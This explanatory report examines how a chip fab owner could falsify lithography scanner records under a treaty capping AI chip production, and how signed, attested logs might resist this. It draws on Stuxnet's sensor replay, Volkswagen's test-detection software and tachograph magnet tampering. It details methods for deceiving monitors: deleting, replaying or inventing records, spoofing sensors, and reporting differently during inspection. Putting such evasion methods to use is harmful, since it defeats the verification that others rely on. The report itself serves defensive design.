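# Falsified lithography scanner logs and how to make scanner records tamper-resistant

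## What lithography scanners record and why a treaty would rely on it

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. Each scanner keeps a log of its work. If states agreed to limit how many chips for artificial intelligence (AI) anyone may make, an inspector would want the logs from chip factories, or fabs, because every wafer goes through scanners many times before it is cut into chips. But the fab's owner controls the building, the network and much of the software that the logs pass through, so it could alter them, replay old ones or make them up.

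The host is the scanner's owner or the state behind it. The verifier is the treaty body or rival state that wants to know whether the host's records are true. The vendor is the company that built the scanner, either ASML in the Netherlands or Nikon or Canon in Japan. Nobody appears to have published a design for tamper-resistant scanner logs or installed one, so the case for any particular defence is based on how the machines work and on older fields such as nuclear safeguards.

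### How a scanner prints a chip

A scanner sends light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where the light lands. The optics cover only a narrow strip at a time, so the mask and the wafer slide in opposite directions until the strip has swept a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm. That rectangle is called a field, and printing one field on one wafer is an exposure, the basic event in a scanner's log. The machine then steps to the next field. After the last field, other tools develop the resist and etch the pattern or fill it with metal, and the wafer comes back for its next layer.

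Today's advanced fabs use two kinds of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners take theirs from an excimer laser, and the best of them, the immersion tools, use a wavelength of 193 nm and hold a film of water between lens and wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners work at 13.5 nm. They get this light by heating droplets of tin with a laser, and because air and glass absorb it, they need a vacuum and mirrors in place of lenses. The wavelength matters because the finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows

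$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \, \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where the half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines, λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and $k_1$ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. An immersion tool has an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nm. For the standard EUV tool, with an NA of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nm.

A fab without EUV can make finer patterns by splitting one layer across several masks and exposing the wafer once per mask, a method called multi-patterning. This takes more time and money, and it produces more exposure records for every chip.

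Scanner use sets a ceiling on chip output. Suppose a fab's scanners make $E$ exposures in a month, each trip of a wafer through a scanner takes $F$ exposures, and each finished wafer needs $P$ trips. The number of finished wafers $W$ then obeys

$$W \le \frac{E}{F \times P}$$

Real output falls below this ceiling because fabs also run test wafers, and they strip and reprint badly printed wafers. The weak point is $P$, which depends on the chip's design. A host that overstated $P$ would make the ceiling look lower than it is, so a verifier needs a well-founded minimum for $P$ as well as a trustworthy $E$. The ceiling holds only for the scanners the verifier knows about.

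### The path of one exposure record

Vendors keep their log formats private, so the path described here is reconstructed from general practice in chip factories. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), one of the few open descriptions of this kind of data, covers fab tools as a class and notes that they collect data through built-in sensors, which in an etching machine might measure the etch rate or gas flow.

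As a scanner prints a field on a wafer, detectors in the light path measure the energy of the laser pulses, position sensors track the stage that carries the wafer, and another sensor measures the height of the wafer's surface so that the machine can hold focus. The vendor designed and calibrated these instruments, but they are in the host's building.

The scanner's computer turns the readings into a record that includes a time, the machine's identity, and the names of the job, mask and wafer. The vendor wrote the software that does this, but the host's staff operate the console and can reach the disk and the power switch. Dose and position come from the machine's instruments, but the scanner copies the wafer and product names from the fab's software, and its clock may take the time from the fab's network. Even with a perfectly preserved record, a verifier would therefore know that the machine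 exposed something at a certain dose but would have to trust the host about what the wafer was.

From there the record, or a summary of it, goes to the fab's manufacturing system, the software that schedules every wafer in the fab. Fabs commonly connect tools to this system through SECS/GEM, a family of message standards from the industry association SEMI. At this stage the host controls the network, the database and the administrators. An inspector who asked today how many wafers a fab had processed would most likely get a report from this database, and so would see a copy that the host could edit at any time.

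A second copy of some data goes to the vendor, which monitors its machines remotely to service them. This traffic also crosses the host's network, so the host can cut it off, though the vendor will notice. Once the data arrives, the vendor controls it. ASML has spoken publicly about monitoring connections and abnormal behaviour, but whether data on individual exposures reaches its servers is not public. The verifier could get a copy only through the host or the vendor.

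### What treaty proposals ask of fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research nonprofit. Under Article 6, a technical body would monitor AI chip production from fabrication onward. Production would stop at any facility where tracking is not feasible, and an executive council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. Exposure counts would be most useful for verifying such a cap, which nobody can check without a count that the host did not produce alone.

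The draft treaty leaves the monitoring methods for fabs to an annex that does not yet exist. The next article, on data centres, is much more concrete and lists six methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. For fabs, Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant. They concede that chips are harder to verify because their function is not visible from the outside. Wafers are also small enough for one person to carry a box of 25, so a guard at the gate is a poor substitute for a count taken at the scanner.

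Other proposals go a little further inside the fab. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors visit fabs and review their records to establish how many chips they make. This is probably the closest any of the proposals comes to using scanner logs, and it assumes the records are accurate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating chips when they are made, through physical inspection or fab monitoring, and then continuing to monitor them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a fab has shut down as agreed. Electricity use is a less precise signal for a fab that is allowed to run and has agreed only to stay under a production limit.

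*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) pays the closest attention to the machines themselves. It sketches a hypothetical regime, which it says is not a policy suggestion. Makers of advanced chip-making machines would account for each one they produced, and inspectors would search fabs for undeclared machines and look for tampering and diversion. A footnote considers inspecting the machines directly to make sure that they build the agreed features into chips, but warns that this could be much harder technically, disrupt the fab and expose its secrets. The same worries apply to reading a scanner's logs, which would reveal a good deal about how a fab gets its results.

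Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight such proposals into categories. By their tables, six of the eight include some tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. No category covers records from production tools, but they say that tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips would strengthen control over fabs, mainly against covert fabs that might become feasible later.

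The proposals that specify a machine usually specify the EUV scanner, which would leave out most of the relevant machines in China. The Washington research centre CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers own 343 of ASML's immersion DUV scanners, including 270 of the NXT:1980i model and 28 of the more advanced NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i (*Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера*, 2026, in Russian). China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, roughly 70% and 68% of ASML's worldwide sales of the type. With multi-patterning, such tools can make chips of the 7-nm generation. CTS wants a total export ban on these tools, which is a reason for caution about its count, but even half as many scanners would make a treaty confined to EUV weak.

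ASML is also not the only scanner maker. The Chinese company Aishengna has launched its own immersion DUV tool, according to a report carried by Euronext. The tool will probably need years of improvement before it rivals ASML's, but a scanner from a Chinese maker would send no data to ASML.

### The 2026 dispute over a missing EUV scanner

A dispute over where scanners are has already tested the value of a vendor's records. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and it has never been allowed to export them to China. In the spring of 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that Washington believed one might be operating there. Bloomberg reported the meetings in June. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that the commerce department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether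 it had proof.

Senior officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of bad faith and said it had shipped EUV-related equipment to Chinese customers, including special gear for transporting the machines. They showed no records and did not claim to have proof that an EUV scanner was operating in China. ASML denied both accusations. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, a Reuters report of 19 June by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, quotes the company's statement that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine."

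ASML had by then circulated a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" among officials in Washington, following a meeting with Lutnick in April. Jacobs summarised the document, which Bloomberg saw, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that it listed as decommissioned, none of them in China. It said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

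Some physical facts support ASML's denial that one of its EUV scanners was shipped to China. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. The only EUV tool that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, ever bought is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in an interview on 2 July that his government was not investigating the allegation. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that many industry experts thought the shipment of a whole machine highly unlikely, though some believed that related components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the American claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

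ASML's telemetry, the data its machines send back to the company, is good evidence for part of this claim. If a working scanner stays connected with no unexplained breaks and ASML's engineers visit it, it is almost certainly where ASML thinks it is. The 26 decommissioned machines presumably send nothing, so accounting for them depends on records of who holds them or how they were scrapped. Telemetry also cannot show that the list of 340 is complete, or that nobody has assembled a working tool from parts. For those, ASML needs its production and shipping records.

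The telemetry may well settle the matter for ASML, which can see the data, but an American official who already doubts ASML's good faith gets a document in which ASML describes its own data. None of the published accounts mentions a way for a government to check the telemetry independently. Gore-Langton repeats Bloomberg's remark that ASML was left to prove a negative. Better records could reduce that problem if an outsider could test them.

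Relying on ASML would be more awkward under a treaty. The host country might be China, which has little reason to accept the word of a Dutch company that works under Dutch export law and American pressure. ASML's link to the scanners also depends on a continuing business relationship, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could stop the maintenance of machines already in China, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). ASML said nothing about output in the dispute, so even if a scanner is known to be in its proper place and switched on, it might have printed a thousand wafers yesterday or four thousand.

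### An example scanner

Whether a defence would catch a false log often depends on a calculation, which needs figures for a specific type of scanner. The example here is an immersion DUV scanner, because Chinese fabs have many of them. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any particular unit.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laser pulse rate | 6,000 pulses a second (6 kHz) | Usual rating of current immersion lasers |
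| Field size | 26 × 33 mm | Largest field a standard scanner prints |
| Exposures per wafer | 96 | Count on which ASML commonly quotes throughput |
| Speed | 200 wafers an hour | Below the 275 that ASML advertises for the NXT:1980Di |
| Running time | 80% of the day | Assumption; varies from fab to fab |
| Wafers a day | 3,840 | 200 × 24 × 0.8 |
| Exposures a day | 368,640 | 3,840 × 96 |

"Wafers a day" here means passes through the scanner per day. If a chip design needed 30 passes through immersion tools (an illustrative figure), this machine could support at most 128 finished wafers a day.

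The 96 exposures, each 26 by 33 mm, add up to about 824 square centimetres, while a 300 mm wafer has an area of only 707. The total is larger because some fields extend past the wafer's edge. Fabs print these partial fields so that later steps such as polishing work evenly across the wafer, but partial fields yield fewer chips or none. An inspector who multiplied exposures by chips per full field would therefore overstate output, even with an accurate log.

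If all 343 immersion scanners in the CTS estimate ran at this rate, they would make about 126 million exposures a day. Inspectors could read only a sample of the records, so software would do most of the checking.

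## How a host could falsify scanner records

A host that has agreed to a production limit could falsify its scanner records in two ways. It could hide exposures, so that its scanners appear to have done less work than they did. Or it could report every exposure but lie about the product, for example by recording AI processors as phone chips, or production wafers as test wafers.

If a host with twenty scanners like the example machine hid 5% of the work on each, the hidden output would equal that of a whole scanner, or 128 finished wafers a day, and each log might still look normal. Mislabelling is easier, because the scanner takes its product names from the host. A full field covers 858 square millimetres, enough for one very large processor or eight phone chips of 100 square millimetres each, and the exposure record would look much the same for both.

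### What the host controls

The host controls the building, network, staff and power supply, and perhaps the scanner's clock. A cautious verifier should assume that it can also change the scanner's software, however well the vendor protects it, because the machine will be in the host's building for years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, similarly requires the system to withstand government hackers who attack the hardware, software and supply chain. The host will probably also know how each check works, since it will have helped to negotiate them.

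Some things are outside the host's control. It cannot take back a record that has reached a server abroad. Printing a wafer uses light, electricity and machine parts, whatever the log contains. The host also cannot be sure its staff will keep the falsification secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify rules on AI computing, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The researchers expect that the other three, which use chip features or attached devices, will be possible to circumvent until much more research is done.

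The vendor is also normally outside the host's control. But if a Chinese fab used a Chinese scanner, the verifier would have to treat the vendor's servers, engineers and signing keys as if the host controlled them.

Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. That assumption suits a treaty, because a host that no longer cared about appearances could expel the inspectors. A covert host will prefer methods with an innocent explanation, such as a failed disk or a network fault, so the verifier will often have to judge a pattern of small problems without finding a forged file.

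No published work seems to list the ways to falsify a scanner's log. The classes below come from following the path of an exposure record, with some help from research on other machines. In *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing*, Mahesh, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) examined a machine tool that combines 3D printing with milling and found places where an attacker could alter the instructions, replay old signals or feed false readings to the controller. Their attacker mainly wants to spoil the owner's parts or steal designs. An owner who is the attacker could also, for example, delete the log, switch off reporting or use a second machine that nobody else knows about.

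### Deleting, editing and inventing records

Deleting records takes the least skill, but it is hard to keep the remaining records consistent. A wafer that needs 30 passes leaves 30 sets of scanner records and many more on the tools that coat, etch and measure it. If the host deletes one pass, the wafer seems to have skipped a layer, so the host has to remove the wafer from every tool's records and renumber the rest. The gap in time is harder to hide. At 200 wafers an hour, deleting 1,000 passes leaves five hours in which the scanner appears to have been idle while its laser fired and its electricity meter ran. A hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, would reveal the deletion if someone outside the fab held a recent fingerprint.

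Editing records doesn't change how many there are. A host close to its monthly limit could change the dates on some exposures to a quieter month, or it could change product names. Any copy that left the fab before the edit will then differ from the host's version. If the host enters a false product name before the scanner makes the record, every copy will contain the false name. An inspector would then have to examine the mask, which determines what the scanner prints, or the wafer itself.

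A host may invent records as a cover story, even under a production limit, where the invented exposures add to its count. It could fill a gap in the log with a low-output shift that never happened, or invent test wafers to account for laser pulses that the verifier has counted. It could also move a scanner to a secret site and have software send records as if the machine were still in place. ASML's alarm for lost connections would not go off if the software kept the connection alive, but an engineer who came to service the machine would find it missing.

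Invented records have to agree with each other and with records from the rest of the fab. They need the noise and slow drifts of real measurements, and each invented wafer needs a matching history on the etching tools. The host has years of genuine data to imitate, so a verifier cannot count on crude mistakes, but statistical tests may catch subtler ones.

### Replayed records and false signals

A host could also replace the records of a busy week with genuine records from a slow one. Suppose the example scanner makes 3,840 passes in a day and the host substitutes a day with 2,000. That hides 1,840 passes, or 176,640 exposures. The substituted readings are real, including their noise, so they will pass a test of whether a scanner could have produced them. The host has to change the dates and wafer names and make the records consistent with those of the days before and after. The noise may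 still reveal the copying, because two wafers should never produce the same long series of height readings. If the host alters the readings to avoid a match, it is again inventing data.

All of these methods change a record after an accurate measurement. The host could instead interfere with the measurement, for example by putting a device between a sensor and the scanner's computer, or by changing the calibration that converts a voltage into a dose. Software that works correctly would then record and sign a false number.

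Falsifying a scanner's energy readings is difficult because the scanner uses them to adjust the exposure. If the sensor reads low, the scanner will give the wafer too much light and may ruin it. A host that wants both good wafers and a false log has to send the true signal to the controls and a false one to the log, or falsify a signal the controls do not use. Designers can make this harder by taking the logged value from the same signal that controls the exposure. A false total would still have to agree with a separate count of laser pulses.

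### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a precedent for both replay and false calibration. The plant uses thousands of centrifuges to spin uranium gas at high speed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), describes Stuxnet's purpose as changing the code on industrial controllers and hiding the changes from the plant's operators.

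An early version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protects the centrifuges from high pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it worked. The malware placed itself between the sensors and the plant's own control program and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values. It then closed valves to raise the pressure and played the recording in a loop until the attack ended. The control program kept running on false inputs, but its commands no longer had any effect. The control-room screens and any automatic alarms received the same false values. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that separate pressure controllers would treat any reading as normal. Symantec found that this version waited about 30 days for the plant to reach steady operation before recording.

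The later version of Stuxnet, which attacked the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the normal control program for up to an hour, so any monitoring software would have read the last normal speeds from the controller's memory. Many accounts say this version also replayed recordings, but Langner explains that it did not. A scanner's log could go wrong in the same way if a counter stopped updating and the software kept reporting its last value.

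Nobody discovered Stuxnet by noticing the replayed data. Someone submitted a sample of the early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. In 2010 a Belarusian firm found the later version, which spread more aggressively and was easier to recognise as malware. That version still contained the replay code but no longer ran it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Natanz regularly and reported how many cascades, or linked groups of 164 centrifuges, were running. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used those reports to show that in one section of the plant the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 11 of the section's 18 cascades. The paper concluded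 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, but the inspectors' counts did not establish why, and it could not rule out poor manufacture. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, which helped to mask the damage.

A scanner's data could be falsified at the same point as at Natanz, between the sensor and everything that reads it. The operators at Natanz were the victims of the deception. They wanted the truth and could walk into the hall, where, Langner notes, experienced staff without ear protection might have heard the centrifuges slow down. In a fab, the operators would be part of the deception, and the verifier would be the one seeing false data.

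Scanner data is also harder to loop than steady pressure readings. At 200 wafers an hour, a 21-second recording covers little more than one wafer, and the next wafer has a different surface. The host would need a much longer recording, but it would have many of those in its own archive.

### Running the scanner while reporting is off

A host that can print wafers while reporting is off may not need to falsify data. Networks fail, disks fill up and scanners need maintenance, so even an honest fab will have gaps in its records. If the example scanner ran for 90% of the day and the host declared only 80%, reporting the extra 2.4 hours as downtime, the host would hide 480 passes. At 30 passes per finished wafer, that is 16 wafers a day, or 12.5% of the declared output.

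The host then has to explain the gaps plausibly. Maintenance should involve parts and engineers, a network fault should affect neighbouring tools, and the gaps should not cluster in the weeks when the fab has most to hide. Exposures made during a gap still use laser pulses and electricity and wear out components, and the wafers still need records on other tools. If the host also switches off the electricity meter, the verifier can ask about that gap too.

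A more careful host could keep reporting turned on whenever an inspector might be able to check it, and run the scanner differently the rest of the time.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognized a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the regulators' violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

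The approval process relied heavily on the company's honesty. According to the plea agreement that Volkswagen later signed with the US Justice Department, a manufacturer seeking approval had to submit its test results and describe every device that altered the emission controls. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016) reports, citing the criminal indictment, that Volkswagen later updated the software in cars already on the road to recognise tests more accurately, and presented the update as a repair. A verifier would have the same reason to worry about updates to a scanner.

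The deception came out because researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured three diesel cars with portable instruments over five routes in California. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both met the limit on the official test cycle in the California regulator's laboratory, and neither showed a fault code. The third car mostly stayed within the limit on the road. The study did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

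The road measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Volkswagen's admission came about 16 months after the study. The company at first denied using such software, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). It admitted using it in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Employees kept deleting files even after that, and the company's guilty plea, announced by the Justice Department, included obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

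The portable instrument in this case is relevant to scanners because it took nothing from the car's own computer. An independent meter on a scanner would work on the same principle, but it would be much harder to install. Researchers can test cars on public roads without the maker's help, while a scanner never leaves the host's building. The car instrument also measured the regulated gas directly, whereas a scanner meter measures light or electricity, from which the verifier has to work out the number of chips.

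Another difference is that Volkswagen built the cars and wrote the rules for their software, whereas a host normally buys its scanners from a vendor that may not want to help it cheat. On the other hand, Volkswagen's software had to detect tests by itself, while a fab's staff know when an inspector arrives and could change the scanner's settings by hand. An occasional visit with a portable meter would therefore be a weak check, and a meter that runs all the time would be much better.

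### Scanners that nobody declared

If the host has a scanner that the verifier does not know about, the verifier has no log to test. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computing from making sure there is no undeclared computing, and scanners need the same division. Perfect records from every declared scanner would settle what those scanners did, but would not rule out undeclared ones.

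A host could run an undeclared scanner in a hidden fab or beside the declared machines. A hidden fab would also need everything else that chips require, including etching tools, pure water, power and trained workers, which would give inspectors more to find. An extra scanner in a declared fab would be easier to supply, but wafers that went to it for some of their layers would have too few passes on the declared scanners. The host would have to hide those wafers completely or invent the missing passes.

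As in the ASML dispute, the verifier would have to use the vendor's records of production, shipping, service visits and spare-parts orders. Shavit, whose plan for AI chips depends on a similar supply-chain count, concedes that governments may be unable to find many of the chips already sold. Older scanners would be similarly hard to find where ownership records are poor. Unauthorised parts would further weaken the evidence.

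### What a signature can stop

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a record, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a secure module inside the scanner signed each record, the host could not edit a stored record or write a new one that would pass this check unless it obtained the key or got the module to sign false data. That would be a large improvement on a database that the host can edit at will.

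Signing scanner records with a module would still leave most of the methods open. If the host deletes a record, no invalid signature remains to reveal the deletion. If the host presents an old record again, its signature is still valid, so the verifier also needs a trustworthy date or number inside the signed data. A module will sign a false product name or sensor reading as readily as a true one, and it signs nothing while it is off. Signatures also fail to prove a record's origin if an attacker obtains the signing keys. The later version of Stuxnet carried stolen digital certificates, which allowed it to pass as legitimate driver software on Windows computers.

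The table assumes that the host has not obtained the signing key.

| What the host does | Does a signature on each record stop it? | Defence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes records | No | A hash chain, with signed summaries held outside the host's control |
| Edits stored records | Yes | The signature itself, from a secure module in the scanner |
| Enters a false product name | No | Inspection of masks and wafers; comparison with other tools |
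| Invents records | Yes, unless the module accepts invented data as input | A protected key, plus independent meters |
| Replays old records | Only if the signed data includes a reliable date or number | Numbered records and statistical tests for repeated data |
| Feeds false signals to a sensor | No | Protected sensors and wiring; independent meters |
| Runs the scanner while reporting is off | No | Meters that keep running; limits on unexplained gaps |
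| Uses an undeclared scanner | No | Shipping, service and spare-parts records; intelligence; searches |

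## Putting a secure module inside the scanner

The key that signs scanner records should not be kept on the scanner's computer, because the host can access it there. Designers of phones and servers solve a similar problem with a root of trust, a small protected piece of hardware that holds the key and does little else. The methods below come from such devices, and how they would fit a scanner is inferred.

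### How a module proves what it is running

The obvious model is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most modern PCs. Its specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, is also an international standard, so rival states could build and test chips to the same specification.

The chip first needs a key that nobody else has. The safest method is for the chip to generate a key pair internally and never release the private half. The manufacturer then reads out the public half and signs a certificate that ties it to a genuine chip. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference model for this kind of checking, that an attacker might still get a manufacturer to certify a key that the attacker controls. If the factory generates keys elsewhere and copies them into the chips,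 it must protect the copying too. Either way, whoever signs the certificates has a lot of power over the system.

A genuine chip could still be in the wrong machine. *SEDAT* (Dave, Wiseman and Safford, 2021), an open-source system for checking computers remotely, therefore verifies a second certificate, which binds the TPM to a particular computer and lists its parts. For a scanner, this certificate would list the machine's serial number and the sensors connected to the module. Without it, the host could move a genuine module to a test bench and feed it invented exposures.

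When the machine starts, the root of trust can check its software in two ways. Secure boot blocks any program that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot lets the program run but first records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does. A small program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and so on up the chain. At each step the TPM updates a register:

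$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the next program's fingerprint, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and $H$ is the hash function. According to OpenSecurityTraining, this "extend" operation is the only way to add data to the register, so a program that loads later cannot overwrite the result with a value of its choice. Loading different programs, or the same programs in a different order, produces a different final value.

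Remote attestation lets an outsider check that value. The outsider sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the module signs it together with the register. Nobody could have known the nonce in advance, so the signature must be new. The outsider then checks the certificates and compares the register with reference values for approved software. For a scanner, the vendor would have to supply those reference values.

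Birkholz and colleagues divide this work among three roles. The attester is the device, the verifier assesses its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. Under a treaty, the scanner with its module would be the attester, the treaty body's technical staff would be the verifier, and the member states would be the relying parties. This division also helps with secrecy, because the states would receive only the assessment and not the evidence, which reveals a lot about a device's internal state, including any outdated software an attacker could exploit.

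Attestation has limits even when the cryptography works. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRACES* that checking the stored code misses attacks that hijack a running program without changing it. A compromised device can also withhold its response. Their prototype, on a small commercial microcontroller, records the path the program takes through its code and sends signed reports from a protected part of the chip. After each report, the protected part pauses the main program until the verifier acknowledges receipt.

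A scanner built this way would stop printing whenever the fab's network failed, and the verifier could halt production by withholding acknowledgements. Few hosts would accept that. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification devices that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A scanner module could instead let the machine run and flag the missing acknowledgement as a gap to explain.

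### Showing that nobody swapped the firmware

An attestation describes the software at only one moment, so a host could load approved software for the check and altered software afterward, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) was present the whole time.

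One option is a firmware update that removes the ability to turn off secure boot. Chip makers have tried this before, and attackers found exploitable flaws. Another is a hardware counter that can only go up and advances on every clock cycle the device runs without properly signed firmware. A firmware swap would then leave a permanent mark, but the counter has to be part of the chip's design, so it suits a new module better than a scanner's existing computer.

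The verifier could also send attestation requests at random times and demand a fast answer, so that a host has no time to restore the approved firmware. This needs a live connection, and many hosts would prefer to keep the module off any outside network. The time limit could be fairly loose for the scanner's main software, since a machine this complex presumably takes minutes to restart. A small module restarts much faster and would need a tighter limit.

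Electricity meters could supply evidence that the device ran without interruption. Baker and colleagues also suggest giving a device a password at startup, which it keeps only in memory that a power cut erases. If it can still return the password a month later, it has not lost power since. Scanners need restarts for maintenance and updates, so the verifier would have to issue a new password each time and match the restart to a service record. The password check is cheap, and a retrofit module could do it without changing the scanner.

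All of these depend on the lowest layer of firmware, which nothing beneath it can check. If that layer is malicious, it can report the approved version's fingerprint as its own. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose taking a sample of chips, stripping them layer by layer, and scanning the memory that holds the first program to run. If the verifier distrusts the vendor's reference values, both sides could produce them together by emulating a compliant startup.

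### How drivers defeated the digital tachograph

The European Union's digital tachograph is probably the closest working precedent for a scanner module. It records the driving and rest times of lorry and bus drivers, whose employers own the vehicles and may profit from a false record. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) counted about six million vehicles with tachographs at the end of 2010, more than 1.5 million of them with digital ones.

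The system has a recording unit in the cab, connected by cable to a motion sensor on the gearbox. An approved workshop pairs the sensor with the unit using a special card. The unit and the card each hold part of a master key, so neither can complete the pairing alone. The sensor then sends its pulses along with encrypted data that the unit uses to check them. A device spliced into the cable could add or remove pulses, but the pulses would then not match the encrypted data.

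Drivers put a magnet on the gearbox instead. The sensor detects turning gears by changes in a magnetic field, and a strong magnet masks those changes. The sensor then sends correctly encrypted messages reporting that the vehicle is at rest. This was the most common way to tamper with a digital tachograph, according to Commercial Motor's *Gone are the days when it was alleged you could* (2010). Commercial Motor also reported that magistrates in Rochdale fined one driver £200 for it. Some drivers also used another person's card to record a co-driver who wasn't there, which resembles a host entering a false product name.

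European regulators responded by adding evidence from outside the sensor. A recital on EUR-Lex, written after the Commission's research centre had studied attacks on tachographs, calls for protection against magnets and independent sources to corroborate the movement data. The "smart" tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since June 2019, compares the motion sensor with satellite positioning. A second version from August 2023 can also authenticate the satellite signal, so that a fake transmitter cannot imitate it. The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023) explains that the authentication service was not ready in time and that the first units need a workshop visit before they can use it.

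Police and transport officers can now read part of the data by radio from a passing lorry. The unit transmits whether the sensor and satellite data have conflicted, how many times the power failed in the past ten days, and when the latest attempted security breach began. Officers use these signals to decide which vehicles to stop, and must confirm any suspicion by inspection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires states to train officers, including on manipulation devices. A scanner module could send a similar short list of warnings without revealing any process data.

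Digital tachographs still had weak points after official approval. The Commission's 2011 assessment listed failing seals, weaknesses in the encryption, and fraudulent or negligent workshops, although it also reported that enforcers widely considered the recorded data tamper-proof. In a scanner, the engineer who replaces a sensor and pairs the new one with the module has a role equivalent to the workshop's.

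Signed scanner data would have the same weakness that the magnet exposed. Suppose altered scanner software prints all 96 fields on a wafer but reports only 90 to the module. The module signs a record of 90 fields, and the signature is valid. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM doesn't gather measurements itself and depends on another component to supply them. They therefore require that the part being measured be unable to give false values to the part that measures it. Whether a scanner meets this requirement depends on where the module takes its reading.

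### Where the module takes its reading

A module could read data at the host interface, in the machine controller, or at a sensor.

The scanner reports to the fab's manufacturing system through the host interface. A module there could be a separate box that copies and signs the messages. Installing it might take an hour and would not require opening the scanner, and the module would have access to little beyond what the fab's database already holds. But the host controls both ends of the connection. It could change the scanner's software, or disconnect the scanner and attach a computer that imitates one. A module here would therefore do little more than stop the host from editing old records.

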